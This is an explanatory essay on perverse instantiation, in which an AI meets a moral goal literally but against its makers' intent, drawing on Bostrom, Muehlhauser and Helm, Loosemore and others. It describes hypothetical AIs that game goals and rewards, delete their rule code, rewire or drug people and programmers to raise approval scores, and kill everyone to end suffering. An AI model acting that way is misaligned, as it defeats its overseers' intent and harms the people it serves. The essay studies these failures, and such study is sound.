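# Perverse Instantiation of Moral Utility Functions and the Case for Mental-State Dependence

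## Moral utility functions and what counts as perverse instantiation

Perverse instantiation occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) satisfies the goal its makers gave it, but by means they would have forbidden had they thought of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this failure in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. In his best-known example, people ask an AI to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin.

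The problem can also arise when the goal is moral, such as increasing happiness or reducing suffering. Philosophers have argued about such goals for centuries and have stated some of them quite precisely, so a designer might be tempted to give one to a machine as a formula. The machine's behavior then depends on how it uses the formula, and explaining this requires some decision theory.

### How a maximiser chooses

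Decision theory breaks a choice into a few parts. A state, written s, is a full description of how things stand. An action, a, is something that the agent (the person or machine making the choice) can do in that state. The action leads to a new state, s′, which is the outcome, and usually the agent cannot be certain which outcome it will get. A utility function, U, gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

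EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to s′, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the well in a village of 100 people has gone bad. The council asks an AI to fix the water supply and defines utility as the percentage of residents who have clean water. The AI can drill a new well, with an 80% chance of supplying everyone and a 20% chance of supplying nobody, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Or it can send water by truck, which reliably reaches 70 people, for an expected utility of 70. A maximiser drills, and the council has no complaint, though a cautious councillor might have preferred the truck. Now suppose the AI can also evict people. If it evicts the 30 residents the truck cannot reach and sends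 the truck to the other 70, every remaining resident has clean water. By the council's definition, the expected utility is indeed 100, so a maximiser evicts the 30.

The eviction resulted from the particular utility function the council wrote down, and it would be too quick to blame utility functions as such. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the usual argument for them. If an agent's preferences are complete (it can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), then some utility function expresses them, at least for a finite set of outcomes. Without these properties there may be no most preferred outcome to choose. Utility functions can also express rules. A ban on eviction becomes a very low number for any outcome that contains evicted people, and when two rules conflict, the agent can compare the numbers to decide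 what to do. (Choice under uncertainty requires further conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, because the sizes of the numbers then matter as well as their order.) So some utility function would have ranked drilling first.

### A formula for the good

A moral utility function has the same mathematical form as any other. It is moral because its designers want it to measure how good an outcome is for everyone concerned, rather than how profitable it is for a company or how convenient it is for a council.

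The standard model is classical utilitarianism. It is also the starting point for two researchers in the Netherlands, Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of tasks people can). They quote the principle of utility of Jeremy Bentham, the theory's founder, who approved or disapproved of every action according to its tendency to increase or diminish the happiness of the party concerned. If that party is a whole society, a maximiser can use the principle in this form:

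U(s′) = w₁(s′) + w₂(s′) + … + wₙ(s′)

Each w is the welfare of one person in the outcome s′, and n is the number of people in that outcome. For Bentham, welfare is pleasure minus pain. The outcome must include everything that follows from the action, since a classical utilitarian counts next year's pains as well as tonight's.

This function would probably have protected the villagers, because the evicted residents are still people and their misery lowers the sum. But it also has gaps. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined giving a pleasure-maximising theory to an unstoppable genie, which fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the same intense pleasure. The sum is enormous, and a few utilitarians might accept the result, but most people who would ask a machine for more happiness surely would not.

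The utility function is outcome-only because its sole input is the resulting state, s′. The starting state and the action affect the score only through their effect on s′. The welfare terms are for the people who exist in that state. The function has no separate term for the reaction of someone who considers the plan beforehand and finds it appalling.

### The definition and its history

Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes and criticises Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation, in which an AI finds a way to meet "the criteria of its final goal" that goes against what its programmers intended when they set that goal. (A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake.) For a case to fit, someone must have stated a goal definite enough for an outcome to satisfy it; a machine that breaks down or misses its target has failed in some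 other way. The intention behind the goal must also include something the stated goal leaves out, and the optimiser must be able to find an outcome that satisfies the stated goal but not the intention. The village council's function was flawed from the day the council wrote it, but nobody could have learned this from watching the AI while drilling and trucking were the only options.

Intention is the weakest of these conditions. Wolf-Brenner points out that if "unintended" covers every method the programmers did not have in mind, nearly everything useful that an AI discovers is perverse. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of their second game astonished Sedol and AlphaGo's creators, and AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The creators had not intended that move, but they had built the program to find such moves.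 Wolf-Brenner suspects that people are confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated". He also objects to blaming the machine when the goal was vague. In his view, a cook who gives you a ham sandwich has not violated your intentions if you asked for a sandwich without mentioning that you are a vegetarian.

The AlphaGo objection is fair, but the definition can be repaired, because an intention can exclude things that nobody has thought of. The village council would say at once that the eviction plan was not what it meant by fixing the water, whereas AlphaGo's makers had no reason to say that move 37 was not what they meant by winning at Go. So a result is a perverse instantiation if the people who set the goal, as they were when they set it, would reject it as a way of meeting that goal. Their state at that time is specified so that an AI cannot make a result acceptable by drugging them into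 agreement afterwards. The sandwich objection is about blame, which the definition does not assign, and the vegetarian has a lunch she cannot eat whether or not anyone is to blame.

The idea is much older than the term. In *Superintelligence 12*, her 2014 notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace traces it to King Midas and stories about genies, and identifies the 1947 story *With Folded Hands* as its first application to AI. Muehlhauser and Helm discussed it in 2012 under the name "literalness". Their Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told, has two properties. The first, "superpower", means that it reaches its goals by highly efficient methods that people do not expect. The second, literalness, means that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and so acts against what people regard as common sense. Bostrom's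 term, from two years later, refers to what happens when an agent with this second trait acts, rather than to the trait itself.

Later writers mostly treat "perverse instantiation" and "literalness" as names for one problem. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), lists literalness in goal setting as a largely unsolved issue. Aliman and Kester cite that article and Bostrom for "perverse instantiation", and cite Yampolskiy's 2015 book *Artificial Superintelligence* and Muehlhauser and Helm for "literalness". Hibbard is an exception. He equates Bostrom's term with what he calls corrupting the reward generator, in which an AI tampers with the humans whose values supply its reward. That is one kind of perverse instantiation, but the term also covers cases like the eviction of the villagers, where the AI leaves everybody's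 values alone.

The word "perverse" can wrongly suggest malice. John Danaher, summarising Bostrom's argument for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, explains that the AI's method is perverse to us because human programmers have biases and filters, some innate and some learned, that keep them from considering certain options. An AI may lack these filters. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* contrasted the genie in a story, who often twists a wish on purpose to teach the wisher a lesson, with an agent that does exactly what achieves its goal and violates unstated goals as a side effect. Only the second kind of agent is at issue here.

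### Reward hacking, Goodhart's law and wireheading

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour whatever earned the most. Reward hacking occurs when the program finds a way of collecting the reward that the designers did not want. Wolf-Brenner describes an experiment in which researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and the seekers learned to surf on crates over the hiders' shelters by exploiting the way the game implemented movement. Reward hacking and perverse instantiation both arise from a gap between what designers specify and what they want. But the reward in reinforcement learning is a tool for shaping behaviour during training, and the resulting program may not have any goal that one could write down. Perverse instantiation presupposes an agent that has the formula as its final goal and searches for the best means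 to it. Cases of reward hacking are therefore real but somewhat indirect evidence about what a maximiser with a moral formula would do.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exam scores track what pupils know until money and places depend on them. Then some students bribe teachers, hack into school computers or copy from others, as Yampolskiy recounts in discussing what he calls counterfeit utility. The law concerns proxies, which people measure because they usually go along with something else, and which stop doing so reliably once they become targets. But the author of a moral utility function may not regard it as a proxy. A sincere hedonist who writes down total pleasure believes that she has written down the good itself, and she can still get a world that she abhors. Goodhart's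 law also doesn't require a powerful optimiser, since a few thousand pupils who each cheat a little are enough to make exam scores unreliable.

Wireheading takes its name from 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains. The rats pressed a lever for the stimulation until they lost interest in food and water, and died early. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the machine counterpart as an agent shortcutting its reward sensor. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses the word for manipulating the measurement process instead of doing the task, and gives formal conditions under which controlling the reward channel strictly beats doing the task.

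Whether wireheading is also perverse instantiation depends on the goal. If an AI's final goal is to maximise its own future reward signal, seizing the signal and holding it at maximum literally satisfies that goal, so Danaher's IEET summary treats it as a perverse instantiation. Muehlhauser and Helm set reward-seeking agents aside because a utility function over states of the world works differently. If the village AI considers overwriting its own score with 100, it has to rate the resulting state by its current function, and in that state people still have no clean water. The overwrite therefore gains it nothing, provided that the function refers to the water and not to a gauge reading.

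The border between wireheading and perverse instantiation is not sharp. Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines an AI whose task is to increase air pressure. If it rewrites its reward counter, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, it is clearly wireheading. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has failed its makers badly, but he doubts that this counts as wireheading. Another of Bostrom's examples adds to the confusion. An AI implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres to make them happy, which turns the people into wireheads even though the AI has not tampered with its own reward.

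### When the makers dislike the answer

Suppose some bullfighting enthusiasts build an AI and tell it to reduce suffering, including animal suffering, and it closes the bullrings. This looks like perverse instantiation, because a capable optimiser met the goal they stated and they hate the result.

The bullfighting case is probably not perverse instantiation, if the enthusiasts meant what they said. By contrast, Muehlhauser and Helm expect that an AI whose final goal is to minimise human suffering would "find a way to painlessly kill all humans", since without humans there is no human suffering. The makers of that AI can say that it got their goal wrong, because they wanted people to live with less suffering. The bullfighting enthusiasts can't say this, because they wanted both less suffering and bullfights, and the AI's action exposed an existing conflict between the two.

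One way to check is to ask how the enthusiasts would have reacted if the AI had ended an equally cruel sport that didn't interest them. If they would have cheered, then their intention covers bullfighting, and they object to losing a sport they enjoy. The check is not perfect. They may have assumed that the AI would work through persuasion and law, in which case closing the rings overnight by force does violate their intention, whatever one thinks of bullfights. Or they may never have decided whether bulls counted, in which case there is no fact about what they intended for the definition to apply to.

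Whether an instantiation is perverse is also a separate question from whether it is morally wrong. An AI could do great wrong by faithfully carrying out its makers' intentions, or benefit everyone by thwarting a wicked intention. The makers' disgust is evidence that something has gone wrong, but the bullfighting enthusiasts feel it too, so a remedy that relies on such reactions must handle both cases.

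As a remedy, Aliman and Kester propose that an AI's utility function should score the whole transition, from starting state through action to outcome, and that the score should depend on the evaluator's mental state. The evaluator is always a human member of the society the AI is meant to serve.

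## How a moral goal is met to the letter and missed in intent

A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness needs a utility function that captures it. Bostrom (2014) uses this example in *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted by Petersen (2016) in *Superintelligence as superethical*, he explains that no programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it all the way down to mathematical operations and addresses in the computer's memory. Bostrom adds that similar issues would arise with justice, freedom or democracy.

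A definition of happiness that a machine can compute will probably capture only something close to happiness, and a capable maximiser can exploit the difference. It might produce only the outward signs of happiness, or the feeling without the life that usually goes with it. It might also get rid of people whose unhappiness would lower the score, or remove people's capacity to condemn the result.

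### Producing the sign without the thing

Someone who tells an AI to make us smile probably imagines jokes, but an AI that maximises smiling would paralyse our faces into a permanent smile. Even a good comedian makes an audience smile for only an hour or two in an evening. Paralysis is also more efficient, which is the reason Danaher gives in an IEET summary of Bostrom, but the AI would choose it even if jokes took no effort.

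The goal is also vague. Wolf-Brenner notes that it doesn't specify what counts as a smile, who "us" refers to, or whether the AI should maximize the number of smiles or their length or intensity. On some readings, many smiling corpses would satisfy it. He also describes an AI that improves schoolchildren's grades by giving them the answers to the next test, so the grades no longer indicate learning.

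Bostrom considers the obvious fix of asking the AI to make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles. The AI obeys the new wording by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles, and everyone grins as before without being amused.

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard seriously proposed a goal close to this one. He suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Hibbard argued in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) that people have to accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can design the motives of their machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about goals of this kind, objected that such a machine might fill everything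 within its reach with "tiny molecular smiley-faces", which Petersen quotes from a 2011 paper.

Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build a recogniser that reads human expressions better than people do, and people don't mistake a molecular drawing for a happy human. Yudkowsky answered, roughly, that the machine would not be confusing the two. Designers train a recogniser on examples, and many different rules fit the same examples. Some of those rules give tiny drawings a high score. A machine that learns one of these rules will pursue tiny drawings, even if it knows that its designers had people in mind.

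Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the point with an old story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well, even on pictures it had not seen before, but failed when the researchers took a fresh set. The photographers had taken the original tank pictures on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. The story may well be a legend, but this kind of mistake does happen.

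Hibbard is probably right about the drawings, because designers who know of the objection can include drawings in the training examples. But this only covers objects somebody has thought of. Even a recogniser that identified happiness perfectly, and never mistook a paralysed grin for it, would still give a positive result for people made happy by a wire in the brain.

### Producing the feeling by a short cut

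In Bostrom's electrode example, the AI uses implanted electrodes to keep everyone's pleasure centres running permanently. Unlike people whose faces are frozen into smiles, these people really do feel wonderful. But their happiness has lost its usual connection with friends, work and everything else the AI's makers had pictured along with it.

A more scientific definition of pleasure doesn't help much. Muehlhauser and Helm try one from neuroscience, on which pleasure is a "gloss" that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. An AI that maximised pleasure in this sense could use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to everything people experience. Or it could rebuild their brains so that one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground, gets the maximum gloss. A broader definition, which counts any reward signal in a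 brain or a computer as pleasure, makes human beings unnecessary and again leads to the genie's universe of tiny minds.

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from our dislike of these worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. They acknowledge that hedonistic utilitarianism still has defenders, and a committed hedonist can answer that the dislike is mere squeamishness. For her, the electrodes may not be a perverse instantiation, because she would accept them as a way of meeting her goal.

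Aliman and Kester quote a cruder example from Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence*, in which an AI whose goal is to make all people happy forcibly lobotomizes everyone. A lobotomy cuts connections in the front of the brain and often left patients placid and apathetic, so it is a poor way to make people happy. The example makes more sense if the AI measures happiness by the absence of distress, since a patient who no longer worries about anything would score very well.

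Aliman and Kester think these cases show, among other things, that happiness was the wrong goal. Psychologists have developed broader measures of well-being that treat happiness as only one part. One, PERMA, consists of positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Another combines frequent good feelings, infrequent bad ones and life satisfaction. Aliman and Kester think it implausible that people with frozen smiles, electrodes or lobotomies would meet a standard like PERMA.

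Aliman and Kester are surely right if the AI assesses people's actual relationships and achievements, since a person in permanent bliss has neither. But psychologists usually measure these things with questionnaires, and if the utility function refers to the answers, the AI can manipulate the answers. It might drug people until they report deep friendships they don't have, which would again produce the sign without the thing it is meant to indicate. Aliman and Kester concede that even the goal of making everyone flourish leaves open the possibility of killing people.

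### Removing the people who count

Yampolskiy's other way of making all people happy is to kill them. He points out that with zero people around, all of them are happy. The logic is sound, because "all people are happy" means that no person is unhappy, and an empty world has no unhappy people. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. The programmer meant that people should exist and be happy, but wrote down only that they should be happy.

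Negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should minimise suffering, leads to the same outcome. If utility is minus the total amount of suffering, the highest possible score is zero. Any inhabited world contains some suffering, so it scores below zero however pleasant it is otherwise. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore expect a machine with this goal to kill everyone painlessly, since painful deaths would lower its score. The objection is older than the worry about AI. Muehlhauser and Helm cite a 1958 paper by the philosopher R. N. Smart, who imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly.

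An AI can also meet a moral goal by preventing people from being born, without killing anyone. In one of Wolf-Brenner's examples, it reduces deaths in childbirth by sterilising every man, and the deaths fall to zero because there are no births. Any goal defined only as the absence of something bad can be met in a similar way. Hunger, disease and crime would all disappear if there were no people, but nobody who campaigns against them intends that.

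### Removing the judge

Bostrom also considers giving an AI something like a moral sense. The AI's final goal is to act so as to avoid the pangs of a bad conscience, and it meets this goal by removing the part of its own mind that produces guilt.

The village AI gained nothing by overwriting its own score, because its goal was about water. The goal in Bostrom's example is about guilt, and the operation does eliminate guilt. The goal's designers relied on a connection between guilt and wrongdoing, but left wrongdoing out of the goal.

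An AI can treat human judges in the same way, as Muehlhauser and Helm show in discussing desire satisfaction, the standard of preference utilitarianism. By this standard, things go well to the extent that people get what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm choose a version in which a desire is satisfied only if the thing a person wants actually happens, so the AI cannot succeed by lying to people about whether it has. But it can still succeed by changing what they want, and Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why it might.

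An AI told to satisfy people's preferences might change them instead, for two reasons. First, people's preferences are incoherent. The same patient may accept an operation when the doctor says that 90 per cent survive and refuse it when she says that 10 per cent die. No possible world satisfies both preferences, so it may be easier to rewrite them. Second, different people's preferences conflict. If two villagers each want to be the only mayor, one will be disappointed. But if the AI rewires everybody to want only to lie on the ground, it can satisfy every desire. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned against an AI that fulfils our values by changing them.

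Whether this plan gets the highest score depends on which preferences the utility function counts. Most people today would strongly prefer not to be rewired. If the function counts the preferences people had before the AI acted, the plan thwarts nearly all of them. The plan succeeds only if the function counts the preferences people have afterwards, or if it doesn't specify a time and the AI can pick the more convenient one. The same question arises for any function that takes human approval as an input, so it is a serious problem for Aliman and Kester's remedy.

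### Four people, counted three ways

Suppose an AI looks after four people on an island and measures their happiness from 0 to 10. It can educate them, which leaves two at 7 and two at 6. It can fit all four with electrodes, which puts each at 10. Or it can kill three and leave the island to the fourth, who lives comfortably at 9 and believes the others have sailed away.

The designers still have to tell the AI how to combine the numbers. They might ask for the highest total, the highest average, or the fewest people below 7.

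| Option | Happiness | Total | Average | People below 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educate | 7, 7, 6, 6 | 26 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Electrodes | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| One survivor | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Electrodes win on the total and on the average. When the AI counts people below 7, electrodes tie with killing, because neither option leaves anyone below that line. Education, presumably what the designers hoped for, doesn't win under any of the three rules.

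The designers see this in a simulation and forbid electrodes. An AI that maximises the total now educates the islanders, because that gives a total of 26, compared with 9 if it kills three of them. An AI that maximises the average kills the three, because that gives an average of 9, compared with 6.5 from education. An AI that minimises the number of people below 7 also kills them. For a designer who chose the average, the ban makes the outcome much worse, because three people die instead of all four being left in a permanent stupor.

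Yampolskiy's empty world has a total of 0, so the total rule ranks it last. Nobody there is below 7, so it ties with the single survivor on the count. Its average is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the behaviour of an AI that maximises the average would depend on what number its program returns in that case.

### Closing one loophole at a time

Banning the top-ranked option doesn't change the formula, so the other options keep their order and the second-ranked one moves to first. If that option scored highly for the same reason as the banned one, the makers will dislike it just as much.

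On the island, the AI might respond to the ban on electrodes by drugging the drinking water, which would leave everyone at 9.5, for a total of 38, compared with 26 for education. The designers can forbid drugs as well, but even an AI that maximises the total will return to education only when they have forbidden everything that scores higher. They would have to think of all those options in advance, while the AI searches for the ones they missed. According to the IEET summary, Bostrom regards his own examples as a tiny sample and allows that there are others that humans may be unable to think of at present.

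A broader ban, such as one on all interference with the brain, would leave the AI with nothing it may do if read strictly, because even a joke makes people smile by affecting their brains. A looser reading needs a definition of "interference", and the AI can look for gaps in that definition. In Bostrom's patched version of the smile example, the word "directly" was supposed to separate forbidden interference from the permitted kind, and it failed.

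Petersen shows that even the goal of making paperclips raises many such questions. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is only 20 nanometres long, or so flimsy that it would snap when first used? Programmers could settle some of these points beforehand, but many would remain. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more things like it does not help either, because someone must then specify which similarities matter. A copy could match the sample in its history, or in the dust particles on its surface.

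Muehlhauser and Helm reach a similar conclusion about moral rules. Rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation. Even a single rule against harming humans gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms somebody. If the rules are restrictions separate from the machine's goals, they are obstacles to those goals, and the machine might delete the code that contains them or build a new machine without them. Hibbard's later book has a milder example, in which a company tells an AI to maximise profits. Hibbard expects this AI to avoid harmful acts whose legal consequences would lower profits, but to commit them if it can escape those consequences.

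If the rules are part of the goals, the AI has no motive to delete them, because its current utility function rates a world in which it breaks them as bad. But as Muehlhauser and Helm point out, someone has to define "harm" and "human". If the designers define harm as pain in the nervous system, the rules allow the AI to do anything to people under anaesthetic.

Designers cannot rule out perverse instantiation just by asking for enough instead of a maximum. The IEET summary gives Bostrom's example of an AI with a target of a million paperclips. The AI can never be completely certain that it has reached the target, so it keeps making more to be safe. The designers could tell it to stop once it is 95 per cent sure, but nothing guarantees that it will become 95 per cent sure by a method people would find natural. The goal in the island example, "Nobody below 7", also sets only a threshold, and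 both electrodes and murder satisfy it.

Danaher, who wrote the summary, admits that he doesn't know what to make of Bostrom's argument, given how many remote possibilities it brings in. His doubt is reasonable, because the argument shows only that designers who patch a goal cannot be sure they have closed every loophole, not how likely a given AI is to find a remaining one or to have the power to use it.

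One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought it would be enough to tell an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, with the broad proviso that it must not kill people or otherwise prevent the world from going on as usual. The commenter argued that any perverse way of making the paperclips would violate the proviso, and that there is no reason to suppose an AI that cannot understand the proviso could understand "make ten paperclips". This is a good reply for paperclips, but it is less useful for moral goals, which usually require the world to stop going on as usual. An AI that ends a famine, for example, changes the future for everyone who was about to starve and everyone they will go on to meet.

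### Choosing a better formula

Designers can also change the formula so that what makes an option bad gives it a low score. A formula that totals happiness does this for killing on the island. Killing three people removes 19 or 20 points of happiness, far more than the survivor's extra comfort adds.

The average and the count go wrong because they leave out the dead. The designers could fix this by scoring all four people who were alive at the start and giving each dead person 0. Killing three of them would then produce an average of 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, compared with 6.5 for education. It would also leave three people below 7, rather than the two left by education. With electrodes still forbidden, education scores best under all three rules.

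This repair is better than a ban because the designers don't need to list forbidden ways to kill. Poison, starvation and methods nobody has yet imagined all put a zero in the same place. Petersen makes a similar point about paperclips. If an object must have a real chance of being useful to count as a paperclip, a paperclip maximiser is much less threatening, because it can no longer turn all the paper and all the people into paperclips.

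Even after this repair, electrodes score highest under all three rules when they are available, because the designers have changed how the AI combines happiness scores but not what it counts as happiness. The new formula also requires the AI to know who was alive in the starting state, which it cannot infer from the outcome unless the outcome's description includes a record of the dead. The formula leaves out anyone born later, so the AI could neglect the islanders' children without lowering its score. If the designers add future people, they must decide how to compare populations of different sizes, and maximizing total happiness is notorious for favoring enormous populations.

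Muehlhauser and Helm name more than a dozen moral theories that they had no space to examine, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories and prioritarianism. They invite readers to test these, and don't claim that every moral theory fails. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. One simple version adds up the square roots of people's happiness, so that a step from 1 to 2 counts for more than a step from 8 to 9. On the island, education then scores about 10.2, electrodes 12.6 and the single survivor 3. Electrodes come first and the single survivor last, as they do under total happiness, so a prioritarian AI would leave the islanders alive and wire up their brains.

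A rule based only on the worst-off person gives a worse result, although it sounds even kinder. With electrodes forbidden, it ranks the killings above education, because the lone survivor is at 9 and the worst-off person after education is at 6.

Muehlhauser and Helm end by recommending one family of designs that evaluate actions by their consequences, in which the machine pursues what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. They hope that these preferences would be simpler and more consistent than the ones people have now. They leave open whose preferences the machine should start from and how it should improve them.

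## Whether an intelligent system would misread a moral goal

An AI that could paralyse every face on Earth or rewire every brain would have to understand people very well, so surely it would also understand that nobody who asks for happiness wants either of those things. Hibbard made much the same argument to Yudkowsky about the tiny smiling faces, and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore suspects that most people outside the field would agree. If they are right, perverse instantiation requires a machine that excels at everything except understanding its own instructions, and it is hard to see how anyone could build one.

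### The maverick nanny

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) makes the most detailed case for this view. The nanny is an AI that maximises human pleasure by putting everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore also discusses a version by Muehlhauser, in which a superintelligence told to maximise happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He finds a contradiction in both stories. The machine is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that benevolence might involve violently forcing people into jars. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this.

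Loosemore blames an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows the doctrine may be unsure about many things, but once it has concluded that the drip is best, no protest can make it consider that its reasoning went wrong. Yet an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because abstract concepts such as happiness are vague, its probabilities may contain errors, and it often has to cut a calculation short. Its programmers could point to the drip as an example of this kind of error. Loosemore thinks the story works only if the machine answers that it doesn't care. He considers such a machine incoherent and expects it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

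Loosemore's preferred alternative is a "swarm relaxation intelligence", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single statement of the goal controls such a system, so one badly worded goal cannot ruin it. He counts the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples, and counts no working general-purpose AI of the rigid, logical kind. The comparison is a little unfair, because Loosemore admits in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, that nobody had built a general-purpose AI on the swarm principle either.

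The weak point in his argument is that doubting its own reasoning can help a machine correct mistaken beliefs about the world, but not a wrong goal. Suppose the village AI is certain that the council never meant it to evict anybody. Eviction still scores 100 by the council's formula, compared with 80 for drilling. The AI has made no error that the council could point out. The protest is excellent evidence of what the council wanted, but the utility function has no term for that.

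The same knowledge would change the AI's choice if the council had written a different function. Suppose the AI's goal is to fix the water in whatever sense the council meant. It is 99% sure that the council meant clean water at home for all 100 original residents, and gives a 1% chance that it meant the literal percentage of whoever is left. Eviction then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 100 = 70.3. Drilling scores 80 on either reading, so a maximiser drills. Loosemore is right that a machine can treat the wording of its goal as a possible mistake, but this affects its choice only if someone has given it a goal that depends on what the wording was meant to say.

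### Asking the programmers first

Loosemore thinks this would be easy. Part of the AI's program, which he calls checking code, could compare its plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky himself once called a check of this sort an extremely good idea. But he warned that an AI designed to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring the programmers' brains.

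Loosemore finds this absurd, because an AI that has to ask before it acts would also have to ask before it rewires anyone. In a longer version of the argument, he accuses Yudkowsky of assuming, without saying so, that efficiency overrides every other directive, and says that the failure disappears once designers rank efficiency lower.

The two men are describing different designs. Loosemore is right if the AI may not act at all without permission, because rewiring the programmers without asking would break that rule. But an AI that maximises the programmers' satisfaction breaks no rule by rewiring them. Ranking efficiency lower wouldn't help here, because the rewired programmers would be more satisfied than any honest improvement to the code could make them.

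Loosemore's version is clearly safer. But its designers still have to define what counts as asking and what counts as a free and informed answer, and an AI has subtler ways than surgery to influence a reply. They also have to define which actions are important enough to need permission, because an AI that must ask before every small step would be useless.

### Knowing without caring

The best-known reply to the objection is "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bensinger argues that programmers write an AI's first utility function when they understand human values imperfectly. The AI may later come to understand those values completely, but it still acts on the function they wrote. The programmers could try telling it to drop its original goals and become friendly as soon as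 it understands what friendliness is. But that instruction is also code, and they would have to define friendliness in it before they had the AI's help.

Bensinger's title is easy to misread. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the utility function its makers gave it, maximises it exactly, and is indifferent only to what they meant by it.

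People can be similarly indifferent to the origin of their own motives. Barnett quotes a 2017 research agenda from MIRI, which observes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. The example shows that someone can understand why she has a desire without the desire changing. It is less useful for predicting what an AI would do, because natural selection has no intentions and cannot object, whereas programmers can watch what a machine does and correct it while it is still weak enough for them to do so.

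In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky makes a related point with an imaginary machine that understands nothing. The Outcome Pump keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. The pump also has a button for registering regret, but it makes any future in which he presses the button extremely unlikely, and a flaming beam falls on him before he can reach it.

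The man in Yudkowsky's story wanted his mother alive, unburned and not terrified, and if possible still with her family and her dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In 2024 he added a note complaining that people were citing the story as a prediction that AI would struggle to understand human values. He had meant it to show how much information a machine's goal must contain, which is separate from what the machine can predict.

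The regret button also shows the risk of trying to repair a utility function by adding people's reactions to it. The man's setting penalised pressing the button, so the pump prevented presses but left him with every reason for regret.

### Which claims are in dispute

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a clever machine could have a foolish one. In his review *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015), a researcher who is trying to build AGI, objects to the words "in principle". He notes that the laws of thermodynamics also permit your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, but nobody worries about it. He would rather know which goals real machines are likely to have, given that people will build them, teach them and live alongside them.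 He also suspects that machines that guard a fixed utility function would lose out to competitors that don't.

Goertzel thinks Bostrom's examples are a problem for "certain simplistic approaches" to building AI, above all those that give the machine an explicit utility function. He never claims that a clever maximiser would avoid using electrodes. He argues that a short phrase like "make us happy" has its usual meaning only within human culture. An AI that learned human values by interacting with people, and was not a maximiser, might avoid the problem. He concedes that it could also learn the wrong lessons, or behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so.

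Aliman and Kester quote Goertzel's remark about human culture and agree with him that perverse instantiation is not a general fact about machine intelligence. They disagree with him about the remedy, since they keep the explicit utility function and change what goes into it. They also warn that an AI could become better at solving problems without acquiring the contextual knowledge it needs to interpret human ethics, whereas Yudkowsky and Bensinger readily grant that a more capable AI would acquire it.

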